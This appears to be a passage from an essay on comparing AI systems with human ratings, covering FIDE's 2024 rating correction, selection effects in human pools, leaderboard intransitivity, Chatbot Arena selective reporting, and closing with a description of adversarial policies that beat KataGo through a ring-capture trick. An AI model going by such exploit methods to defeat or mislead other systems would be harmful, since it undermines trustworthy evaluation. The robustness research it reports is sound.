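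The balance then disappeared because the low rating floor and easier conditions for getting a rating brought in large numbers of children and beginners. The most common first ratings now fell between 1000 and 1199, the range where players gained the most in their early games. Few new players entered with ratings that were too high, so little offset these gains. Sonas calls the result a "deflation engine", since new players joined every month and quickly took points from established ones.

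Juniors add to the problem by improving, but Sonas treats improvement separately from a low starting rating. A newcomer who enters 150 points too low will gain those points even if she never improves, and more if she does. A change to the first-rating formula can correct the low start, but juniors keep improving for years afterwards. Since 1976, the national federation Chess Scotland has adjusted for this improvement by adding age-based points to a junior's grade before calculating the opponent's expected score. When two juniors with equal grades draw, each is treated as having drawn with a stronger player, so both gain points.

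### 1500 becomes 1700 overnight

FIDE acted on 1 March 2024. Everyone rated below 2000 received a one-off increase:

increase = 0.40 × (2000 − rating)

Under FIDE's adjustment, a player rated 1000 gained 400 points, one rated 1500 gained 200 and one rated 1950 gained 20. The players stayed in the same order, but the range from 1000 to 2000 shrank to 1400 to 2000, matching the 60 percent that Sonas had measured. TarjeiJS reported on the day of the change, in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, that about 350,000 players, or 85 percent of the list, were eligible. Nearly 70,000 players above 2000 kept their old ratings. Sonas estimated that the change would add about 70 million points to the pool, compared with the 110 million that deflation had removed.

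A hypothetical AI earned a rating of 1600 in February 2024 by playing FIDE-rated people, and the rating was published on a separate leaderboard. Its expected score against a person rated 1500 was 0.64. On 1 March, FIDE raised that person's rating to 1700, and the AI's expected score dropped to 0.36, although neither had played a game in the meantime. If the leaderboard's operator noticed and applied the same adjustment to the AI, its rating would rise to 1760. Its lead would then be 60 points and its expected score 0.59, which is probably more accurate than either 0.64 or 0.36.

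The phrase "1500-rated humans" also changed meaning that day. A player rated 1500 after the correction had been rated about 1167 before it. A developer who announced in April that a system could beat 1500-rated humans was therefore claiming much less than one who had used the same words in February. Unless such a claim is dated, readers can't tell which group of people it refers to.

FIDE changed the entry rules at the same time, to keep the gaps from growing again. It raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, and its formula for first ratings now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Suppose a newcomer scores one point out of five against opponents who average 1500. Without the draws, the first rating would be 1260, because FIDE's table converts a score of 20 percent into a difference of −240. With them, the newcomer has two points out of seven against an average of 1586,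 which the table converts into a difference of −158 and a first rating of 1428. The draws also lower very high first ratings, which the rules cap at 2200. The imaginary draws act as a prior guess that a new player is probably about average, and they matter less as real games accumulate.

Sonas chose 1800 after simulating several alternatives on past games. The number is deliberately a little higher than an ordinary player's rating, so that it slightly counteracts deflation.

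### Would it hold?

Otto Milvang, an international arbiter and a member of FIDE's Technical Commission, wrote a critique of Sonas's analysis. He accepted that the correction would undo the deflation that had built up, but argued that it would not prevent more, because talented juniors would still gain points at the expense of established players. Sonas shared some of this concern. He named points swapped between juniors as the new system's biggest weakness, and thought that FIDE might one day need something like the Scottish method.

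Milvang and Sonas disagree more sharply about the floor. Milvang wanted to abolish it because a floor at 1400 divides chess players into rated and unrated ones and, in Milvang's view, makes ratings between 1400 and 1600 highly unreliable. Sonas's simulations supported keeping a floor, since deflation quickly returned when the ranges below 1400 stayed open after the correction. Milvang's simulations showed only advantages from a different system, which had a revised rating formula and no floor. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they came from testing different rules.

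The rating floor can add points to the pool, because a player who falls below 1400 becomes unrated and must qualify again under the rules for newcomers. Somebody who drops off the list at 1390 and returns at 1430 adds 40 points that no opponent lost. FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025) reports that for a time the software failed to restore players who met the conditions. FIDE had to reprocess past results to bring them back, which slightly changed some of their opponents' ratings.

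Milvang also objected that a single formula can't correct for differences between countries. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and Milvang thought it impossible to tell how much of that difference was real. The correction raises a player at the German average to about 1882 and one at the Indian average to about 1579. This narrows the gap from 505 points to 303, but the factor was calculated for the whole world, without separate evidence about German or Indian players.

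Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, analysed nearly 200,000 games from 2025 between players from different countries and found that Vietnamese players performed 101 points better than their ratings, and Swiss players 64 points worse. A Vietnamese player would then be about 165 points stronger than a Swiss player with the same rating. More than 80 percent of FIDE-rated games that year were between players from the same federation, and those games don't measure how one country's players compare with another's. Ghita is promoting a book that proposes a fix, but the pattern is what one would expect from pools of players that rarely mix.

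### Has the deflation returned?

The first check came seven months after the correction. In *FIDE rating changes*, Ghita (writing as vladchess, 2024) looked at nearly 29,000 players who had joined the list between March and October 2024. Their average rating was 1571. Newcomers over a comparable period in 2023 had averaged 1331, which the correction formula converts to 1599. New players therefore seemed to be entering slightly lower than before, despite the two imaginary draws. Ghita calls the comparison rough and warns against reading a long-term trend into seven months.

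Between March and October the average rating of established players fell only a little, by 3 points for those aged 20 to 38 and by 7 for those over 38. The article calls the remaining deflationary pressure quite mild compared with previous years. Some of these losses may not be deflation, because older players do get weaker and the membership of each group changed during those months.

There is better evidence that juniors were still underrated. The Universal Rating System, an alternative to FIDE's, calculates ratings from the past six years of games at all speeds and gives recent games more weight. vladchess compared the two systems for about 220,000 players and found that players under 19 came out considerably stronger under the Universal system. Since both systems draw on many of the same games, the comparison tests FIDE's formula more than it provides a new measure of skill. Still, established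 players go on losing points when many juniors are underrated.

Ghita's later article, with data up to 2025, reaches a similar conclusion. Players under 18 were still gaining points, but more slowly than before March 2024, which suggests they now start closer to their true level. Players aged 35 to 49 were losing slightly and had benefited little from the correction, and players over 50 were losing the most. The correction had reduced the points lost in each unlucky pairing, but the mechanism "remained intact". A 1900 player who draws with a junior rated 1500 but playing at 1900 strength still loses 8.4 points.

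The cause of the deflation remains after the correction, but it is less clear how quickly the rating gaps are growing again. The most direct test would be to repeat Sonas's original comparison with games played since March 2024. If favourites with a 200-point lead score close to 76 percent, the spread is about right, while a score that falls from year to year would mean the gaps are widening again. Neither of Ghita's articles gives that score.

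### Changes at the top

The correction did not change ratings above 2000, but FIDE has since changed how the best players gain and lose points. For most players, a rating difference of more than 400 points counts as 400, so a favourite's expected score never exceeds 0.92. A grandmaster with a K of 10 therefore gains at least 0.8 points for any win. In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then rated above 2800, gained nine points from eleven wins at two American events, against players rated as low as 1800.

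On 1 October 2025 FIDE removed the 400-point limit for players rated 2650 and above, a group of about 70 grandmasters. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes Sonas's calculation of the effect. Players rated from 2600 to 2799 had scored about 96.5 percent against opponents below 2000, or roughly 12.5 out of 13. With the limit, the expected score over 13 such games is 12, so a grandmaster who scores 12.5 gains 5 rating points. Without it, FIDE's table rounds the expected score up to 13, and the same grandmaster loses 5 points. Sonas was mainly concerned about the jump at 2650, where a player just below gains 5 points and a player just above loses 5 for the same result. Sonas suggested that a limit of 500 or 600 points would probably have matched real scores better.

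The amendment also upsets the balance between rating gains and losses. When a 2700 player meets a 1900 player, the favourite now has an expected score of 1.00, but the limit still applies to the opponent, whose expected score is 0.08. These add up to 1.08, but the game is worth only one point. Even with equal K factors, rating points would disappear from the pool in every such game. These games are too rare to affect the list as a whole much, but the effect could matter to an AI developer who uses the world's top rating as a target, because that rating depends partly on whom the top player chose to play and which rule was in force at the time.

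FIDE has also widened the range of games that count towards standard ratings. A standard game used to require at least two hours per player if either was rated 2400 or more. In 2025 a pilot project let a few events use 45 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move (FIDE, 2025). FIDE made this option more widely available in 2026, with approval for each event. Faster games tend to help the weaker side. In Sonas's data, favourites with a 500-point lead scored about 85 percent in standard chess, 83 percent in rapid and 82 percent in blitz, the fastest form. A standard rating that includes more fast games will measure a slightly different skill, and favourites may find it harder to reach their expected scores.

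A rating list can also change through the points that new entrants bring, as Switzerland's switch to FIDE ratings shows. The Swiss federation planned to stop its own ratings at the end of 2025. Swiss players without a FIDE rating would enter the FIDE list in January 2026 with their national rating converted. A comparison of the two rating distributions had found that their averages differed by only 9 points. But Ghita's figures suggest that Swiss players on the FIDE list are overrated by 64 points. If so, newcomers placed on the same level will be overrated too, and their foreign opponents will slowly gain the surplus points. That would slightly inflate ratings in a pool whose main problem has been deflation.

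FIDE has not ordered a second correction of ratings. None appears among the decisions it lists from its Council and General Assembly meetings up to September 2026 (FIDE, 2026).

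## Who plays, and whom the human entry stands for

Even without any drift, FIDE ratings would describe only the people who play rated chess. A pooled human entry is similarly limited to those who found the site, signed up, kept playing and made an effort, though readers may take it to represent people in general. Each of these steps changes the mix of people, and some raise the entry's rating while others lower it.

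### From everyone to the people who play

The human entry is usually stronger than the general public, because people tend to take up games they enjoy or are good at. Vaci and Bilalić (2016), in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, compared FIDE's list with the German federation's records, which include hobby players. The median age was 39 on the FIDE list and 33.5 in the German records, probably because players enter international tournaments only after reaching a certain standard. If the claim is about experts, though, the human entry can be too weak, because a free website may attract many curious beginners and hardly any professionals.

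The human entry rises if people quit because they keep losing, since the players who remain are stronger, and falls if good players quit because the AI systems are too easy to beat. Chassy (2023), in *Gender Differences*, analysed FIDE's October 2019 list and found almost no difference in average rating between all registered players (1667) and active players aged 8 to 59 (1668). That suggests quitting had little to do with skill, at least among people who had earned a FIDE rating, but the evidence is weak because an inactive player's rating doesn't change while the scale drifts.

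The people who play most count most in a pooled rating, and they usually raise it, because practice improves their play. Howard plotted the ratings of 223 future grandmasters who joined FIDE's list by the age of 12, and found that they improved rapidly at first, then plateaued. A site where most visitors play once or twice mainly records the start of that curve.

The choice of opponents can distort even one person's rating. In 1997 Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in the United States, ranked second on the national rating list with 2789. According to Howard, Bloodgood had organized many events among a very small group of low-rated prisoners, and a writer who examined the games put Bloodgood's real strength at 2300 at most. In a mixed pool like the earlier two-group example, easy opponents instead lower a player's rating, so a site that lets people look for easy wins will tend to underrate those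 who do.

Low effort lowers the human entry. If people who play at 1500 strength abandon one game in ten, their results against an equal opponent imply a rating of 1465. Against an AI rated 1100, the same players' results imply 1361, because more of the abandoned games would have been wins. Prizes might help, though perhaps not equally for everyone. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* cites laboratory studies in which competitive pressure improved men's performance but made no significant difference to women's. Those studies didn't involve games against AI, so they give little idea of how much a prize would change the human entry.

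### The best of a hundred and the best of a million

Claims about the best human depend heavily on how many people have taken part. The best of 100 people is below the 99th percentile only if all 100 are. Each person has a 99 percent chance of being below it, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 people, the chance is practically zero.

The table assumes that skill is normally distributed, with an average rating of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300 points. The last column gives the expected score of an AI rated 2500 against the best person.

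| People taking part | Best person, in standard deviations above average | Points above average | Rating | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 750 | 2250 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1,160 | 2660 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,460 | 2960 | 0.07 |

The same AI would comfortably beat the best of 100 human players and lose badly to the best of a million. For a text game invented last year, the number of people who have seriously tried it may be closer to 100.

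Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, gives a simple approximation for the best of n people:

expected best ≈ average + spread × √(2 × ln n)

This estimate is slightly high for groups of these sizes, giving 3.0, 4.3 and 5.3 standard deviations, but it shows that the best rating's expected lead over the average is proportional to the spread and depends on the number of people only through its logarithm. In the example, going from 10,000 people to 100,000 raises the expected best by about 160 points, while increasing the spread from 300 to 350 raises it by about 190.

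### A test with men and women in chess

Chess offers a way to test this reasoning, because far more men than women play and both appear on the same rating scale. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2009) compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women, pairing them by rank. The German federation's records for April 2007 covered 113,386 men and 7,013 women. The men led by an average of 353 points, and the difference in the number of players alone predicted a lead of 341. The researchers concluded that participation accounted for 96 percent of the gap.

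Their prediction assumed that men's and women's ratings came from the same normal distribution, in which case the best of 113,386 men should be about 0.65 standard deviations above the best of 7,013 women. At hundredth place the difference grows to about 0.94, because the top hundred make up a much larger share of the women than of the men.

Michael Knapp, an epidemiologist, objected that a normal curve is unreliable at the extremes, where the top players are, and used ranks instead. If sex made no difference, the 7,013 women would be scattered at random through the combined list of 120,399 players, with the best woman expected at about 17th place and the hundredth-best at about 1,717th. Knapp calculated the expected gap from the actual ratings of the players at those places. According to *Men, women and chess skill* (Zaragatski, 2014), participation explained between 41 and 71 percent of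 the actual gap by this method, with an average of 66.9 percent.

The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon criticizes the ranking method in his blog post *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2* because ranks ignore the distances between players. Magnus Carlsen was then 70 points ahead of the world number two, who was one point ahead of the number three, and a ranking treats both gaps as one place. The objection has limited force here because Knapp's method uses the real ratings to convert places into points. The method also doesn't require guessing the shape of the curve.

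Several later studies come closer to Knapp's figure. Chassy applied the rank method to the 140,367 active players, 12 percent of them women, and found that participation accounted for an average of 73 percent of the difference. Chassy also reports that a study of 24 countries reproduced Knapp's result. *Sex differences in chess performance*, based on tournament data, also found differences that participation didn't fully explain.

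Studies that compare only the single best man and woman tend to find that the difference in the number of male and female players is enough to explain the gap between them. Ma (2020), in *What gender gap in chess?*, used the ratings of 17,899 men and 1,165 women among the Indian players on FIDE's list, excluding juniors. The top man was 167 points ahead of the top woman. Ma then randomly divided the combined ratings into groups of the same two sizes 100,000 times. The larger group's best player led by 153 points on average. *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess* (2023) reports that participation could explain the gap between the top man and woman in more than 90 percent of countries. But the gap in Ma's simulation had a standard deviation of 93 points, so even a gap of 250 would have been consistent with chance, and the test could easily miss a real difference of 50 or 100 points.

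Howard doubts that participation is the main explanation. The 50 best men have led the 50 best women by about 250 points since 1975, and the gap shows no sign of closing. In Georgia, where about 25 percent of players are women compared with 11 percent on the whole FIDE list, the gap is only a little smaller. This comparison is weak evidence, because the top 50 make up a much larger share of the players in a small country. If a country had 500 women and 1,500 men of equal ability, the difference in numbers would produce a gap about nine-tenths as large as on the worldwide list.

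Hjort accepts that participation matters but regards the wider spread of men's ratings as the main reason for the gap between the top men and women. Among active players rated 2100 or above in January 2026, the 14,671 men and 753 women had similar medians (2211 and 2198), but the standard deviation was 120 points for men and 98 for women. The fitted curve is less reliable for the very best players. It implies that about a dozen men would be rated above 2840, but the highest rating on the list was Carlsen's 2840.

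Counting players can't settle part of the dispute, because participation depends on who joins and who stays. Smerdon (2022), in *Facts and Myths About Gender in Chess*, reports strong evidence that girls drop out faster than boys at every age, especially after 16. An American study that Zaragatski describes found similar dropout rates for boys and girls. Chassy found that women and men had roughly equal average ratings at the ages when both play their best. The overall gap might therefore reflect the women's lower average age (20, against 31 for the men), or weaker women might already have left by those ages.

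The disagreement matters less for a claim about the best human. Even by Knapp's average, the number of participants explains two-thirds of a several-hundred-point gap between groups that play the same game under the same rules.

### What a list of strong players leaves out

Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, examined what happens when weaker players are missing from a rating list. They compared FIDE's list with the German records as of 2008, when each had about 120,000 players. Only the best German players had ratings in the same range as the weakest FIDE players. FIDE's rating floor had long kept out weak players and people who gave up before becoming good.

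The omission changed how a chess career appeared to unfold. Young players first appeared on FIDE's list at around age 10, rated about 1900, and improved slowly. The German records also included players' early years as beginners, so ratings rose much more steeply. FIDE players also seemed to decline faster in old age. Vaci and colleagues argue that such gaps in the data help explain why researchers disagree about when players peak and why men and women differ.

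A floor raises the average human rating an AI is compared with, but doesn't change the best one. In the 10,000-person example, with an average of 1500 and a spread of 300, a list that starts at 2000 would include about 480 people, with an average rating of about 2125. An AI rated 2100 would be below the list's average but above 97.7 percent of all players. Estimating the best player's rating from the list's average, spread and size would give about 2460 instead of 2660, because cutting off the lower part of the distribution makes the spread much smaller.

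The German records are more complete, but they cover only people who joined organized chess. Someone who just plays with a grandchild every Sunday is in neither database. FIDE's list now has a lower rating floor, so the same comparison would probably show a larger overlap today.

### Programmers, freelancers and volunteers

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, provides one of the clearest scales for comparing AI with humans. In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave AI models problems from 54 of its contests and submitted the models' answers to the site. They worked out where each model would have placed among the human contestants, then calculated the rating that would predict that place. They also published the distribution of human ratings as of November 2024.

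| Percentile of Codeforces participants | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10th | 383 |
| 25th | 724 |
| 50th | 1073 |
| 75th | 1382 |
| 90th | 1603 |
| 95th | 1751 |
| 99th | 2157 |
| Highest | 4009 |

A model rated 1603 does better than 90 percent of the people who enter these contests, but its position among programmers in general is unknown. Suppose that 10,000 of a country's million programmers take part and that a model matches the median participant. Then 5,000 participants, or 0.5 percent of all programmers, are better than the model. It could be anywhere from the top 0.5 percent, if none of the other 990,000 programmers could beat it, to the bottom 0.5 percent, if all of them could. It is presumably much nearer the top, since people who enter contests have practised this kind of problem, but the table can't show how near.

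People who quit early may also affect these percentiles. The bottom 15 percent of participants have ratings of 478 or lower, and most of those ratings lie within 90 points of one another. According to Quan and colleagues, a newcomer's rating starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the level of each contest result. Many people in this group may therefore have ratings well below their skill because they entered only one contest. Without the bottom 15 percent, a rating of 1073 would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 41st, but a rating of 1603 would fall only from the 90th to the 88th.

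The top of the table supports Knapp's doubts about normal curves. The ratings of the middle half of participants span 658 points. If ratings were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 490, and the best of a million participants would have an expected rating of around 3450. The actual best is more than 500 points higher, so extrapolating from typical participants would badly underestimate the best human.

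Quan and colleagues also left out the hardest contests because most models could not solve even the simplest problems in them. Of the 54 contests they used, 46 had an upper rating limit of 2100 or less, so they measured the models mainly against ordinary contestants. This suited the models of 2024, but a rating above 3000 means little unless the system has competed against the strongest people.

The Remote Labor Index, which compares AI agents with completed freelance work, used a more experienced group. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts. On average they had worked 2,341 hours through the platform, a little over a year of full-time work, and had completed 89 jobs. The freelancers sold the researchers samples of past work for an average of $41 per project. They presumably chose work they were proud of, or at least work a client had accepted, which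 would raise the human entry above their everyday standard.

These freelancers were experienced but not necessarily the best in their fields. They had earned an average of $23,364 on the platform, or roughly $10 per hour worked, though pay depends on location as well as skill. The researchers advertised in 43 categories of work, so they recruited about eight people per category. With a spread of 300 points, the best of eight people would be expected to rate only about 430 points above average. An agent that outperformed every deliverable in the index would have beaten experienced freelancers, but this would be little evidence of how it compares with the world's best architects or animators.

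TextArena's "Humanity" entry represents online volunteers. Anyone who opens the site can play, so the entry may mix people who study AI, chess players and casual visitors. Someone who builds language models may know how to confuse one, which would raise the human rating even if that person had no special skill at the game. A visitor who has never seen the rules would lower it. Without a record of players' experience, readers can't tell which effect is larger.

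*HUMAINE* (2025) chose its participants more deliberately. It recruited more than 20,000 people in the United States and Britain through the paid research platform Prolific, aiming for about 1,000 in each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted their answers to match census data. It also required conversations of at least three turns and used automated checks to detect people who weren't making an effort. The participants judged chatbots rather than competing against them, but a games site could recruit and weight its players in the same way. If an operator knew that the weaker half of its players accounted for 80 percent of the games, it could give each half equal weight. In the earlier two-group example, this would move the human entry from 1425 back to 1590. However, weighting to census data can correct only for differences the census records, such as too many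 young players, and not for whatever makes some young people join a research panel and others ignore it.

### When a self-selected group is the right one

Self-selection is less of a problem when the claim is about practitioners. A client who needs a 3D model would hire someone who sells this kind of work, so the relevant comparison is with those people, a self-selected group. Comparing the AI with a representative sample of adults would make it look better but would be less useful to the client.

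A claim that compares an AI with humans has to name the group of humans it means, and the people measured have to resemble the rest of that group. The Remote Labor Index meets both conditions well if the claim is that an agent can replace freelancers whom clients hire on Upwork. It is weaker evidence about professionals in general, because an architect at a large firm may never look for work on Upwork. Even for Upwork freelancers, the result would be misleading if those willing to sell old projects were noticeably better or worse than those who refused.

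The task and conditions should also match what practitioners normally do. Codeforces matches contest programming, where people solve short problems against the clock, but it is a poor match for the work of software engineers who spend months maintaining a large program with colleagues. The models' ratings also include a speed advantage, because Quan and colleagues assumed that a model would submit its answer within the first minute and gave it no time penalty. That is reasonable if the claim includes speed, but it makes the rating a poor measure of who can solve harder problems.

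Many of TextArena's games have no obvious group of practitioners. Chess has tournament players and poker has professionals, but people who negotiate for a living include diplomats, lawyers and supermarket buyers, and few of them practise on short text games. A model that ranks above Humanity in negotiation has outperformed TextArena's volunteers at TextArena's version of the task. To claim more, its developer would need to know how those volunteers compare with experienced negotiators.

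## What happens to the human entry as AI systems fill the field

The human entry's position also depends on which AI systems are on the leaderboard. Suppose people beat type A systems in 70 percent of games, lose to type B systems in 70 percent, and play every system equally often. With one system of each type, the human entry scores 50 percent. If developers submit nine more copies of A, perhaps as slightly different versions of one model, the human score rises to (10 × 0.70 + 0.30)/11, or 66 percent. If they submit nine more copies of B instead, it drops to 34 percent.

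### When a rating corrects for the opponents

Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model are meant to account for the strength of the opposition. Scoring 70 percent corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so if a human entry rated 1500 scores 70 percent against A and 30 percent against B, A should be rated 1353 and B 1647. B is then 294 points above A and should beat it 84 percent of the time. If it does, the three ratings fit all the results, and extra copies of A or B don't change the gaps between them. Against ten copies of A and one of B, the human entry scores 66 percent, as its rating predicts. Its rank can still change a lot, from second of twelve in that field to eleventh of twelve with ten copies of B and one of A.

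Now suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time. People tend to beat A, A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat people, as in rock-paper-scissors. This pattern is called intransitivity. The table shows the Bradley–Terry ratings when every pair of entries plays the same number of games and the average rating is 1500.

| AI systems in the field | Human score | Human rating | A's rating | B's rating | Human rank |
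|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | 50% | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | Tied |
| Ten A, one B | 66% | 1609 | 1500 | 1391 | 1st of 12 |
| One A, ten B | 34% | 1391 | 1609 | 1500 | 12th of 12 |

The human entry goes from first to last although nobody's play has changed. With ten copies of A, the ratings predict that people will beat B 78 percent of the time, but they actually win 30 percent.

Ratings that give each player a single number can't avoid this kind of error, because if people are rated above A and A above B, people must also be rated above B. The fit has to get some pairings wrong, and it gives more weight to pairings with more games. Ten copies of A add ten times as many games between people and type A, so the fit matches those results better and the single B's results worse.

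Copies can also distort the ratings without a full cycle. If A and B are evenly matched, B is rated 47 points above the human entry in the field of three. With ten copies of A, the human entry is rated 97 points above B, even though B still beats people 70 percent of the time. A pooled human entry is especially likely to cause such distortions. In the earlier example of two groups behind one rating, the pool's implied rating rose by almost 300 points as its opponents got stronger, so the arrival of better models could be enough to raise a human rating.

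### A rating that ignores copies

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how redundancy affects Elo ratings, using 500 prompts, answers from 17 language models, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They duplicated prompts rather than models, choosing prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro started in first place, but its Elo ranking had fallen significantly by the time they had added 250 duplicates. Duplicate opponents could lower a human entry's ranking in the same way if they are of a type that people do unusually badly against.

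Their remedy treats evaluation as a game with three players. One player picks a prompt, a "king" picks a model to answer it, and a "rebel" picks a model to challenge the king's. The king and the rebel each do well when their own model gives the better answer, and the prompt player does well when the prompt separates the two models. The researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices, possibly random, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by switching to that model while the other two players keep their equilibrium choices.

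Copying a model or a prompt gives the players no new options, so it shouldn't change the ratings. But a game can have many equilibria, and a standard way of choosing among them is to pick the one that spreads probability most evenly over the options, counting each copy separately. With one A and ten copies of B, an even spread gives B ten-elevenths of the probability. Liu and colleagues instead use a measure that accounts for similarity between options, so A gets half and the copies of B share the other half. Under their method, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with 500 duplicates. The method guarantees unchanged ratings only for exact copies, though in their tests the rankings changed gradually when the copies were slightly different.

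In a simple two-player version of the game, where people, A and B form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each type a probability of one-third, however many copies there are. People score 50 percent against that mixture, so they are level with both types of AI. But if B beats both people and A, the equilibrium consists entirely of B, so the human entry is judged only on its 30 percent score against B, and its wins against A don't count. This measure is suited to testing whether people can still compete with the best system, but it is a poor summary of how they do against the systems they usually meet. It also requires enough human games against the strongest systems, which a site can't count on if visitors avoid opponents they can't beat.

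### When people stop playing

AI systems can play thousands of games overnight, while human visitors may lose interest after the launch. Suppose people played 100 games against model X in January. X later played 100 games against Y before X's operator retired it, and Y played 100 against Z, which joined in December. No human has played Z, so its rating gap to the human entry depends on the chain of results from people to X, X to Y and Y to Z. If all these games are close to even, each link is uncertain by about 70 points either way, and the whole chain by about 120. The calculation also assumes that the ratings are transitive, an assumption that failed in the example of people, A and B.

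A human entry that is idle can look more reliable than it is. If the rating method updates only after games, the entry's uncertainty stays as small as it was after the last human game. Meanwhile, newcomers may add points to the pool or remove them, shifting everyone else's rating. People may also have improved since they last played, perhaps by studying the AI systems' games.

The nearest evidence on idle entries comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. People have no entry of their own there, but models often stop appearing in its contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 243 public models and two million of these contests. The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing without any announcement. This had happened to 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of models with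 released weights.

Retiring a model affects the rankings more when the tasks change. The share of Russian prompts on Chatbot Arena rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, and a retired model could no longer gain or lose from the change. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on one type and 20 percent on the other. The first 1,000 contests used mostly the first type, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D was retired halfway through, the final ranking placed B and C too high and A and D too low.

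In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 contests, the fitted ranking was correct when every model could meet every other, but it put the four weakest in the wrong order when each model could meet only some of the others. These simulations show that removing models can reorder a leaderboard. They don't show how much this happened on Chatbot Arena, because the researchers chose the win probabilities themselves. An idle human entry would be in the same position as model D. If a games site added new games or changed its rules after most people had left, the human rating would describe the old version of the test.

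### Unequal access and the operators' reply

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of contests, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3 percent. Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. A games site with the same policy would match most visitors with its strongest systems, leaving the human entry with few results against ordinary ones.

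Some developers could also test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. But noise benefits a developer who can choose which score to publish. If 27 identical versions each had a margin of 20 points either way, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

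The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different figures from its simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objects that these depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. New votes remove the part of the lead that is due to luck, but not any part that comes from one version being better at winning votes, which Arena considers a benefit of testing. Willison, a software blogger, found Arena's first replies disappointing because they didn't address the practice of discarding the lower scores.

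This matters for comparisons with people because only the AI entries are selected this way; nobody recruits 27 groups of volunteers and publishes only the best group's results. Developers may also learn from a leaderboard's data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Chatbot Arena data, it won 49.9 percent of comparisons with a fixed rival on a related test, up from 23.5 percent without such data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena replied that the related test uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. Developers with records of human games from a games site could similarly train their systems to beat that site's visitors without improving much against anyone else.

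Arena announced plans to mark retired models clearly and to disclose that every developer may test several versions before release. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time.

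### The Go programs that amateurs can beat

The board game Go provides a real example of intransitivity among very strong players. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, later beat ELF OpenGo. By the usual logic of ratings, KataGo was far above any person.

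In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network to see how it would play in any position but could not see the network's internal values. An early version tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon when KataGo played without looking ahead, but a simple rule stopped that. The researchers then trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo did not detect that the group was about to be captured. This attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a strength well above the best professionals. It still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

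Yet amateurs could easily beat the attacker, because it played poor Go apart from this one trick. Its 97 percent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so it would rank above KataGo, and by implication above every professional, on a leaderboard filled with copies of KataGo, but near the bottom of one filled with amateurs.

Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could learn the ring strategy and consistently beat several top programs with it, without help from a computer. *Beyond the Board*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the follow-up research, reports that amateurs can too. KataGo was superhuman in that it beat the best people when they played in their usual way, but not in the strictest sense, which includes people who have prepared for this one opponent.

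KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding ring positions to the program's training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this fix and tried two further defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Both kinds of training protected the program well against attackers it had already faced, but newly trained attackers could still beat it. "Visits" in the table measure how much the defending program searches before each move. The researchers estimate that 64 are enough for superhuman play.

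| Defended program | New attacker's method | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

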